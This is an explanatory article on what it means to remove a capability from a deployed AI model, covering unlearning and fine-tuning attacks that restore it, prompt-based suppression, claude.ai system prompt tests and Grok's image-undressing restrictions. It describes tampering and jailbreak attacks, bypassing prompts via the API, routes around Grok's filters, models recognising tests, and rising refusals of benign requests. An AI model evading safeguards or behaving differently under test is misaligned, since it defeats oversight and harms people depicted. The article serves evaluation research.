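# What it means to remove a capability from a deployed AI model, and how to verify it

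## What it means for a capability to be gone

Capability removal is the attempt to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model unable to do one particular thing while leaving its other abilities intact. The target is usually something dangerous or unlawful, such as expert help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computers. Removal is needed because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous and mostly unsorted body of text and acquire abilities that nobody selected one by one.

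To stop a model from doing something, some developers write an instruction to it or put a filter in front of it. Others disconnect a tool, retrain the model to refuse, edit its internal parameters, leave material out of its training, or withdraw the product. Developers can announce any of these changes by saying that the model no longer does something, but the ability is much harder to restore after some changes than after others. Part of the trouble is that the word "capability" is unclear. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin observed in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that capability testing had grown into a subfield backed by regulators and grants before anyone had examined what it means for a model to have a capability. It is at least as unclear what it means for a model to lose one.

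### The layers of a deployed system

A chatbot has several components, and the model is only one of them. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. Developers set them first by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in a huge corpus, and then by post-training, in which further examples and ratings turn it into an assistant that answers some requests and declines others. Ordinary software surrounds the weights. The system prompt contains instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Filters, usually smaller models called classifiers, screen inputs and outputs and can block a response; the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are of this type. Tools such as a web browser let the model do more than write text, and access rules determine who may use the system.

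| Where the developer intervenes | What changes | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Who can reach the system | The whole system, for anyone who still has access |
| Tools | The connection to a browser, a code interpreter or another program | Whatever the model knows about the task |
| Filters | Which inputs and outputs get through | The model behind the filter |
| System prompt | The instructions ahead of the conversation | The weights |
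| Weights, after pretraining | The model's responses, and sometimes its stored knowledge | Often much of what pretraining put there |
| Training data | What the model had a chance to learn | Whatever it can work out from the remaining data |

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a comparison in which one fixed model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on its harness (the program that feeds the model its tasks and carries out its commands). In their own experiment, they built a pipeline around a very small model (1.2 billion parameters), and it found all nine weaknesses planted in a test program. With the pipeline's hand-made components switched off, the same model could not trigger any of them. Because they had tuned the pipeline against those nine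 bugs, the perfect score is little evidence of how it would perform on other software, but those components account for the entire gap between the two runs. A developer who claims to have removed a capability therefore has to specify which system the claim covers, since a model that fails at a task on its own may perform it once someone has built the right program around it.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, group the available methods by the stage of a model's life at which they act. Data-based control shapes the training corpus. The developer must find nearly every document that contributes to the unwanted ability, and must train the model again if some are missed. Learning-based control adjusts the weights or the model's internal activations through refusal training, ratings from human judges, or unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose chosen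 knowledge. It can work from an incomplete set of examples, but further training can reverse it. System-based control covers system prompts, filters, monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and rules on which information may influence which actions. If the information is labelled correctly, these rules can guarantee, for instance, that a model never accesses a bank account because of an untrusted email. Prompts and filters give no such guarantee, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

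Siddiqui and colleagues mainly argue, in a position paper, that capability control deserves to be a goal of its own, separate from alignment. Alignment aims to make a model follow human intentions and values, which depend on context. A question about a virus may be proper in a classroom and alarming elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control, as the paper defines it, sets limits that hold in every context, including against people trying to get round them. Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that these limits, not alignment, account for most of the performance that models lose in post-training. They point to models that refuse harmless requests, but they do not measure the two effects separately.

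One objection to the thesis is that a perfectly aligned model would need no further control. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that attackers manipulate context-sensitive judgement itself, so a backstop is worth having. Another objection is that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse and interconnected for anyone to remove one dangerous piece without harming the rest. They concede that perfect removal is hard, but answer that increasing the resources needed to recover a capability protects against most realistic attackers, whose resources are limited. This is a large concession, because their formal definition requires that nobody can recover the capability, while their defence of the programme requires only that recovery take substantial resources, which a tester can measure.

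### Not shown, blocked, absent

Suppose a chatbot gives no useful answer to a question about making a nerve agent. The model may have the ability but not show it, because the question was badly worded or the model needed a tool. An instruction, a filter or a trained habit of refusal may be blocking the ability. Or the weights may hold nothing relevant. A user may not be able to tell these cases apart.

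Under one definition, from *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present when a model's average score, over a range of questions and phrasings, stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would have to acquire it by explicit training. But the training needed can be very brief, and it would be strange to call knowledge absent when so little training restores it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

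In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) propose a stricter criterion. If a developer has really removed a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the edited weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training, as if the answer had been the other year. In information-theoretic terms, the mutual information between the edited weights and the answer is zero. This can't be measured directly, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by attacking the model and checking what information they can recover.

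A capability has been suppressed, rather than removed, if it no longer shows but someone can restore it with little effort. Removal means that restoring the capability would take about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

### A definition relative to effort

The distinction becomes exact with a little notation. Let S be a deployed system and B an attack budget, meaning the access, time, skill, data and computing power that an attacker has. Let C(S, B) be the best score on some stated test that an attacker with budget B can get out of S. Let R be a reference model, comparable to the one in S except that it never learned the capability. A developer has removed the capability, up to a limit B_max and within a small margin ε, if

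C(S, B) ≤ C(R, B) + ε for every budget B up to B_max.

If the inequality holds for someone who merely types questions but fails for someone with a modest budget, the developer has suppressed the capability.

The definition needs the reference model because training can teach almost anything to almost any model. A rise in score after retraining might mean that the knowledge was still there, or that the attacker has just put it back. Deeb and Roger criticize tests that count the training steps an unlearned model needs to recover, because without a baseline the number of steps can't be used to tell whether knowledge was hidden or removed. The definition also needs the limit B_max, because an attacker with enough resources to train a model from scratch can bring S and R to the same high score, and the comparison then no longer measures anything the developer did.

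A reference model is expensive because it requires a second pretraining run without the relevant material. Deeb and Roger found a partial substitute for isolated facts. They take a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on some and test it on the rest. Any improvement on the rest must come from information the weights still held. To check that the retrained facts did not help the model guess the others, they ran the procedure with invented birthdays on a model that had never seen them, and accuracy peaked at 31.2%. The method does not extend to skills such as writing code, which nobody can divide into independent parts.

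*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can behave as though a capability is gone when it has not been removed. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, the reference model, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly, even on Korean text, so that Korean appeared to be gone by any test of outputs. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where the skills to be removed were multiplication and division. The models were small and the skills clean-cut, but the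 results are enough to show that C(S, B) and C(R, B) can match when the retraining budget is zero and differ as soon as retraining begins.

A budget has several components, some of which can substitute for others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's access to a model, number of queries and computing power, and recorded the best result for each combination. The number of queries and computing power mattered most for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups alike, while access to the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped one answer for another. None of their tasks involved a removed capability, so these trade-offs do not carry over to removal claims. But a removal claim that states only the testers' access, and not their time or computing power, omits much of the budget.

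### Levels of access

Access is still the component that most sharply changes what an attacker can try, and three levels of it cover the cases that matter.

An attacker limited to prompts can only send inputs and read outputs, and every layer of the developer's system stays in place. The attacker can still use jailbreaks (inputs that get a system to do what its safeguards should block), make thousands of attempts, and build their own harness.

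Some companies give customers more access through a fine-tuning service, which lets them upload examples and retrain a private copy of the model on the company's servers. Customers never see the weights but can change them, so they can attack refusal training and unlearning directly.

An attacker who has a model's weights can run it on private hardware without the developer's system prompt, filters or access rules, so any protection has to lie in the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a closed model is exposed in the same way if someone steals its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing before the release of its open-weight Llama 2 and Llama 3 models included no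 such attacks.

Auditors use a related vocabulary of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places fine-tuning on the tester's own data in the grey-box tier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it under a separate heading, "outside-the-box", so the label alone does not show whether a tester could retrain the model. Outside testers often have only black-box access and little time. Charnock and colleagues report that testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, but under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases.

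A developer may also give testers access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without refusal training or with the classifiers switched off. Testing that version directly distinguishes a blocked capability from an absent one. If the unguarded version answers the question, the knowledge was in the weights.

### Putting a number on what came back

Research on capability removal often uses two multiple-choice tests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions on hazardous topics in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, along with an unlearning method named RMU. MMLU has the same format but covers dozens of academic subjects, and researchers use it to check that an edited model has kept its general knowledge.

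WMDP is a proxy by design. Its questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help spread it. Li and colleagues infer from a low score that a model probably lacks what a malicious user would need, but a high score does not mean the model is dangerous, since building a weapon takes more than recalling facts. How far a low score supports their inference depends on how hard evaluators tried to draw out the model's knowledge, because a model can also score low when its knowledge is hidden.

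Suppose a tester uses a four-option quiz to measure a model's knowledge of a subject. Random guessing scores 25% on average. The developer edits the model to remove that knowledge, and the tester then gives the edited model and a reference model the same brief retraining.

| Invented example | Before retraining | After a little retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | – |
| Edited model | 27% | 60% |
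| Reference model | about 25% | 30% |

The edit lowered the model's score from 64 to 27, barely better than chance, so before retraining it looks like a success. Retraining raised the score to 60, recovering 33 of the 37 lost points, or about 89%. The same retraining raised the reference model's score by only about 5 points, which is roughly how much it teaches a model that starts without the capability. The other 28 or so points must reflect capability that was already in the edited model's weights. C(S, B) exceeds C(R, B) by 30 points at a small budget, far outside any reasonable margin, so the edit was suppression under the definition.

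Deeb and Roger use a simpler measure, the recovery rate, which is the edited model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They found a rate of at least 88% for every unlearning method they tried on knowledge from pretraining. The ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model in the invented example stayed at 64% accuracy after retraining, the edited model's recovery rate would be 94%, but a model that answered at random would still reach 39%.

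The share recovered can also mislead, because it can be high even when the edit hid little. If the edit had lowered the score only from 64% to 55%, and retraining had raised it to 63%, the share would again be 89%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about the plain difference between scores before and after an attack, so it compares methods at matched starting scores. It is safest to report the final score next to the reference model's and treat the share as a summary.

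Real results can look much like the invented ones. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model that scored 70% on the biology part of WMDP. Representation rerouting, which did best on their combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, lowered the score to 26%. Their most effective tampering attack raised it back to 66%, recovering about 91% of the loss. Another method, TAR, resisted tampering far better, with the score rising only from 28% to 36%. But that model had trouble producing fluent text, and its MMLU score had fallen from 64% to 54%. A removal score means little without a measure of general ability, because a developer can always remove a capability by damaging the model.

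### One success against many failures

Testing can disprove a removal claim but cannot prove it. The claim is false if a tester, working within the stated budget, gets much more of the capability out of the system than the same effort gets out of the reference model. If the tester fails, the result covers only the methods tried. C(S, B) is the best score over all possible attacks, so any actual attempt gives only a lower bound on it.

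*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how loose such a bound can be. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in programs. Another team then built better scaffolding around the same model, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Treating the original 5% as a ceiling would have underestimated the model's capability by a factor of twenty.

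More prompting does not prove that a capability is gone, because there are too many possible inputs to test. Che and colleagues note that there are more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe. Models may also behave differently under test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Siddiqui and colleagues list among the field's open problems how to certify that a capability is absent, rather than that it merely failed to appear.

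Failed attempts to recover a capability are still some evidence that it is gone when the testers are stronger than the attackers they stand in for. Barnett and Thiergart say testing could in principle settle the risk of human misuse if evaluators reliably outdid attackers, for example by fine-tuning a model that attackers can only prompt. They do not think current evaluations meet that standard, and evaluators lose this advantage once the weights are public. Che and colleagues found some support for the strategy. Fine-tuning attacks on their models usually recovered more than the best prompt-based attacks, so resistance to fine-tuning was a conservative estimate of resistance to prompts. But they tested models of only one modest size, and an attack nobody has thought of yet could break the pattern. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore asks developers who argue that a system is incapable of harm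 to show a safety margin large enough to allow for later advances in scaffolding. Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish each capability figure as a lower bound, along with the prompts, tools and training budget that produced it.

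## Removal by system prompt: the instructions on claude.ai

Adding an instruction is the easiest way for a developer to change a deployed system. A language model writes its reply by predicting what should follow the text it is given. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, that text begins with a system prompt of a few thousand words from Anthropic, followed by the user's question. The model assigns each possible reply y a probability p(y | s, x; θ), where s is the system prompt, x is the conversation and θ stands for the model's weights. Anthropic can change the reply by rewriting s, without changing θ.

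Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) instructs the model to refer people with eating disorders to a particular helpline instead of an older one, run by the charity NEDA, that no longer operates. But the weights still hold the old referral, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 warns that the model may still suggest the NEDA line to people who use it without the prompt. A prompt can also supply information that the weights lack. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 that gives information about events after the end of its training data, which the model has "only from this notice".

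The prompt is absent when someone uses the model through the API, which lets developers connect their own software to it. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that the company's prompt opens every conversation on its website and in its apps, and that updates to it "do not apply to the Claude API". Developers who use the API write their own system prompt or go without one.

### Fable 5 with and without its prompt

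Anthropic tests its models with and without the claude.ai system prompt, which makes the prompt's effect easy to see. For the June system card, Anthropic sent Fable 5 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The share of harmful replies fell by about half, from 3.06% through the API without a system prompt to 1.49% on claude.ai, but refusals of legitimate requests on the same subjects rose from 0.01% to 0.49%.

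Fable 5 also has classifiers, which could affect the comparison. They probably had little effect, since Mythos 5 scored 97.09% through the API without them, within the margin of error of Fable 5's result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, provides a cleaner comparison because Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

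| Figures from the September card | Harmless replies, no prompt | Harmless replies, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, no prompt | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |

With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 looks as safe as Fable 5. Without it, Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies 5.33% of the time, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. Testing only on claude.ai would have missed this decline in the underlying model.

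Fable 5's result on claude.ai is also better in the table than in the June card (99.54%, up from 98.51%). Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests. But the two figures without a system prompt did not change, so something specific to claude.ai may have changed as well, perhaps the system prompt.

The gap was widest in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's policy experts wrote descriptions of users, another Claude model played those users, and graders judged whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5 did so in 58% of conversations without the prompt and in 96% on claude.ai. The 58% figure has a margin of error of 14 points, so the difference is far too large to be noise. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 70% without a prompt, so here too the prompt compensated for weights that had probably got worse.

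A system prompt does not always help. On long conversations about child safety, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92% without the prompt and 85% with it. Some behaviours are also hard to change with instructions. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic added instructions against several faults its reviewers had found in conversations about self-harm, and most became rarer. But one, agreeing with users that self-harm is an effective way to cope, was "less responsive to system prompt steering", and Anthropic said it would consider addressing it in training. The prompt for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, contains a new sentence forbidding this behaviour.

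### The paragraph about drugs

Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model gave specific guidance on using illegal drugs when a user presented the request as harm reduction, or making drug use less dangerous. The model tended to help when the user seemed likely to take the drug anyway. Such advice can save a life or help someone take a drug for the first time, and Anthropic admits that it is hard to decide where to draw the limit.

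Anthropic added a paragraph to the system prompt that instructs Fable 5 not to give specifics such as doses, timing, routes of administration and combinations, even when the stated purpose is harm reduction, but to still give information that could save a life. According to Anthropic, this significantly improved the model's replies to single requests on claude.ai, but training the model to make this distinction "remains a priority for future releases".

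The work was still unfinished in the next release, Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt, the model scored almost two points below Opus 5 on harmful requests, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to illegal substances. In one test it refused to name a dose for an injection but then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades these replies strictly, and many of those it marked as failures discouraged drug use. Still, Anthropic had seen the pattern in earlier releases, and it again relied on the claude.ai system prompt to reduce it.

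Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten the paragraph. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compared the two versions and found that the new one names the kinds of life-saving information the model should give, such as signs of overdose, and tells it to refer users to outside harm-reduction sites for the rest. A developer's product has no such instructions unless the developer writes them. Anthropic encourages developers to include similar instructions for responding to users in distress, but leaves the decision to them.

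Anthropic did not claim to have removed anything, and it published the results without the prompt beside the better results with it. The change does not meet the definition of removal, because knowledge about drug doses was in the weights before and after it, and anyone with an API account can get past the paragraph in the prompt.

### Prompts as a form of unlearning

Some researchers present prompts as a way to make models forget, because only the company that owns a closed model can edit its weights, and retraining a large model is expensive even for the owner.

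One of the earliest methods simply instructs the model not to reveal the chosen knowledge. In-context unlearning (ICUL) puts examples with wrong answers before the question, so that the model continues the pattern. SPUL replaces the words of the prompt with learned numerical inputs. ECO uses a classifier to detect questions on the forbidden subject, then corrupts the model's input. SPUL and ECO need more access to the model than an ordinary customer has.

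*CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a second, very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write a new prompt prefix for every question. The large model then answers with the prefix in place. On forbidden subjects, the small model earns a higher reward when the answer differs from the correct one, and on all other subjects when it matches. The reward also favours prefixes of a suitable length and answers that carry little information about the forbidden fact. Over many rounds of this reinforcement learning, the small model learns to write effective prefixes, while the large model's weights never change. In use, the small model proposes several prefixes, and the large model is instructed to pick or refine one before it answers.

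Part of the objective that CAP minimises is, in slightly simplified notation,

I(a_f ; a | q) − β · I(a_r ; a | q),

where q is the question, a is the correct answer, a_f and a_r are the model's answers under a "forgetting" and a "retaining" prefix, and β sets the balance between them. I stands for mutual information, as in Deeb and Roger's criterion for removal. But their criterion concerns the *weights*, whereas CAP reduces only what the *output* reveals about the answer, and that can fall while the weights hold as much as before.

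*DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a system of the same name that intervenes only when it detects a forbidden question. The system scores each incoming question by its similarity to stored paraphrases of harmful ones, then adds a trained model's score. If the total exceeds a threshold, the system adds a safety policy and reasoning instructions written for that question, which lead the model towards a refusal. Other questions pass through unchanged, so general ability hardly suffers.

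Both teams measured the effect with WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and with MMLU, though the DRAGON team focused on MMLU subjects close to the hazardous ones. The table shows the biology results for three models and includes Li and colleagues' RMU, which edits the weights.

| Model and treatment | Weights edited? | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untreated | – | 88.8% | 84.7% |
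| GPT-4.1, plain instruction | No | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4.1, ICUL | No | 38.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4.1, CAP | No | 35.9% | 80.6% |
| Yi-34B, untreated | – | 74.9% | 72.2% |
| Yi-34B, RMU | Yes | 30.6% | 70.7% |
| Yi-34B, DRAGON | No | 31.5% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untreated | – | 73.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | Yes | 66.8% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DRAGON | No | 26.2% | 68.0% |

A plain instruction barely lowered GPT-4.1's score. CAP lowered it by 53 points, although ICUL's wrong examples did nearly as well. On Llama, DRAGON easily outperformed RMU, the weight edit, but the DRAGON team gave methods that need training examples only 100 synthetic ones, which may have put RMU at a disadvantage. Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that DRAGON generally works better on larger models and on models trained to follow instructions, which makes sense because the model has to understand the instruction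 and act on it.

### Equal scores, different weights

The two treated versions of Yi-34B matter most for verification. RMU brought the biology score down to 30.6% by editing the weights, and DRAGON brought it to 31.5% without changing them. Nobody could tell from these two scores which model had been edited. Yet anyone who can query the second model without DRAGON gets the original 74.9% back, with no retraining. Wang and colleagues describe this reversibility as a benefit of CAP, because an operator can restore the knowledge by removing the prompt generator.

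A drop in a benchmark score cannot, on its own, show that knowledge has left the weights. It shows that the whole system, including the prompt, gave fewer right answers under the test conditions. Li and colleagues infer missing knowledge from a low WMDP score, but that inference holds only if nothing outside the weights lowered the score.

Some scores are too low to be explained by forgetting. On the cybersecurity questions, ICUL lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small model, to 15.9%. A model that knew nothing would guess right about a quarter of the time. To score much lower, it must either be giving replies that the grader counts as wrong, such as refusals, or be avoiding the right options, which takes some knowledge of which ones they are.

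This problem can arise even when a developer isn't fraudulently passing off a prompt as a weight edit, because outside testers with black-box access may not know what text surrounds their questions. Anthropic publishes more than most companies, but its *System prompts* page gives only one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which its published prompt does not mention, and the model described detailed rules for using it. It attributed them to further blocks of instructions that follow the core prompt.

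Testers who want to learn about the weights therefore have to control the system prompt. If the score jumps when they remove it, the capability is still in the weights and the prompt was suppressing it. If the score stays low, they still need the comparison with a reference model.

### Where an instruction is enough

Prompts have the advantage that a developer can change one in minutes, for every user at once, and change it back if it does harm. When Fable 5.1 came out, its prompt had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics and copyrighted characters. Willison noticed that the section appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubted that this was a coincidence. Retraining could not have followed the news so quickly. He also tried one of the prompt's own examples, a request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Fable 5.1 declined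 to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead, in almost the exact words of the prompt.

A system prompt can also be tailored to one product. A medical service might need information about doses that a general chat app should withhold, and both can use the same weights. Many of the people these instructions protect, such as claude.ai users in distress, don't want to get around them. For them, the rise from 58% to 96% is a large improvement, and it hardly matters that the weights are unchanged.

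The case is much weaker when the user is an adversary. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested DRAGON against attacks, including a well-known jailbreak, deliberate typing errors and questions in mixed languages, and it resisted them almost perfectly. But they ran these tests on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, where the detector can look for the author's name, which a jailbreak normally leaves in place. Questions about hazardous biology have no such name to match. DRAGON's detector caught between 96.7% and 98.9% of WMDP questions in their ordinary form, but that doesn't measure how well it catches questions reworded to evade it. The tests also used attacks fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker learns from each failure.

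The Fable 5 prompt suggests two further weaknesses. The model receives the operator's text and the user's text as a single sequence, so a user can write something that looks like an instruction from Anthropic. Anthropic uses the prompt to tell the model to be wary of such passages. The prompt also mentions a reminder that Anthropic may add to a user's message to help the model keep to its instructions in long conversations, which would be unnecessary if the system prompt remained fully effective throughout. Neither precaution shows how often the prompt fails. But Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 was slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when the request was framed as an academic or historical exercise, and Anthropic reports that the claude.ai prompt only partly mitigated weaknesses of this kind.

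An attacker can avoid the claude.ai system prompt by using the API. For subjects where Anthropic expects determined attackers, such as cyberattacks, it also runs classifiers on Fable 5, and these stay in place on the API.

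## Restrictions on a product: Grok and the undressing of real people

A user who wants to avoid the claude.ai system prompt needs an API account. In January 2026, people who ran into a restriction on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could often get around it just by opening a different app or website. On the social network X, which has the same owner as xAI, users can tag the Grok account in a post to get a public reply, or they can use Grok's chat window. Outside X, people can use the standalone Grok app, the website Grok.com, and an image and video generator called Grok Imagine.

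After users had made millions of sexualised pictures of real people with Grok, X announced that it had stopped such edits. The announcement covered only some of the routes users could take to make these pictures, and journalists and researchers soon tested most of the routes.

### The flood and the paywall

xAI had added a "spicy mode" for adult content to its image generator in August 2025. During December, users on X increasingly asked the Grok account to undress people in photographs. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) dates the launch of Grok's image-editing feature to 29 December, after which the numbers rose sharply.

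The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that the Grok account posted between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering them by subject. According to its report, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), 53% showed people in minimal attire, most of them women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18, though not always in minimal attire. Plain requests were enough to get such images, so users didn't have to trick the system. Almost all the posts that tagged Grok were replies to someone else's post, so an edited picture could appear in public directly beneath the original.

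The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images of women, men and children over 11 days. About 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

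X first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. Burgess reported in *X didn't fix Grok's 'undressing' problem* that the account began answering other users with a link to a subscription costing $395 a year, and that people were still using it to make undressing images. Verified users made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. X had changed an access rule, and paying subscribers still had the same system as before.

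### What X claimed on 14 January

X's safety team announced a broader restriction on 14 January, in a statement quoted by Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. X said it had introduced "technological measures" to prevent "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis for all users, including subscribers. It would also block the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". This country-level block covered the Grok account and "Grok in X". A version of the statement in Mashable's *X reportedly still allows Grok-created sexualized images despite new ban* (2026) specifies that the editing restriction applies to the account "on X globally".

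| Route to the model | Editing photos of real people into revealing clothing | Generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear |
|---|---|---|
| The Grok account on X | Blocked for everyone | Blocked where illegal |
| The Grok chat window in X | Not mentioned | Blocked where illegal |
| The standalone app and Grok.com | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

An X spokesperson told WIRED that they understood the country block to apply to "both its app and website". The wording of the statement does not make this clear, and even the company's staff may have been unsure of the block's scope.

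TechSpot (2026) reported that Grok's ability to make these edits had "been removed", a much larger claim than X had made. Quartz pointed out that in blocking the edits by country, X conceded that the capability still exists.

xAI did not intend to remove most of the ability anyway. Musk wrote that week that Grok, with its adult setting on, was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. A model that can edit ordinary photographs and also draw nude imaginary people already has the skills it needs to undress someone in a photograph. To block one and keep the others, the system has to recognise, request by request, that the person is real and that the result would be revealing. That is a job for a filter or a trained refusal, and both leave the skills in the weights.

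The announcement didn't specify which of these xAI had used. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) reports that X and xAI gave slightly more detail in a Dutch lawsuit, where they described input filters that reject certain classes of sensitive requests, particularly those involving child sexual abuse material. When Reuters sent detailed questions, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

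### The routes left open

The restriction seems to have worked best on the Grok account, the route X had named most clearly. AI Forensics found that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall came before the announcement, so earlier changes must explain part of it. The share depends on what users ask for as well as on what the system blocks. But Paul Bouchaud, the group's lead researcher, saw few bikini images of women from the account after the announcement, and told WIRED that X appeared to have "pulled the plug".

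Little had changed outside X. In WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*, reporters with free Grok.com accounts in Britain and the United States removed the clothing from two images of men without meeting any restriction. The Grok app in Britain prompted a reporter for a year of birth and then generated the image. Bouchaud could still produce photorealistic nudity on Grok.com, and used Grok Imagine to put a person who appeared to be a woman into a bikini.

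The Guardian's reporters used the standalone app to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. They then posted a clip to X, where anyone with an account could see it within seconds, as Mashable reported. X had stopped its own account from publishing such images, but users could still make them in the app and post them on X.

On 19 January, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. An "overwhelming" majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026), and AI Forensics also found deepfakes of politicians and images of people it suspected were minors. The conversations show that people were getting a lot of explicit material from Grok five days after the announcement, though xAI permitted some nudity of imaginary adults. They were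 not test requests, so they can't be used to calculate how often a safeguard failed.

### Men, and who counts as a real person

X's statement referred to "real people", which includes men. The Verge (2026) published a test in which a male reporter uploaded fully clothed photographs of himself and asked Grok to undress him. Grok did so for free in the app, in the chat window on X and on the website, which did not require an account. The images showed him in bikinis, fetish gear and sexual poses. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) adds that Grok rarely refused, although it sometimes blurred the result.

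The reporter concluded that little had changed for men. His test supports that, but he used only pictures of himself, so it isn't evidence that Grok treated men differently from women. He tried three routes, but not the public Grok account, which was the one the promise about editing applied to. The Guardian's videos show that women were not safe in the app either. To isolate the effect of the subject's sex, a tester would have to send matching requests about men and women by the same route on the same day.

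It would be easy to explain why a filter protected men less well than women. Most of the victims in the original scandal were women, and a filter built from past complaints may recognise only the kinds of cases people complained about. Testers need to vary the subjects as well as the routes, or they will miss the same cases the developer missed.

### Requests the system should have caught

*X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* (Peters, 2026) reports that The Verge tested the feature on the day of the announcement and still found it relatively easy to make sexualised edits of real people. This failure did not involve an unmentioned website or an overlooked group.

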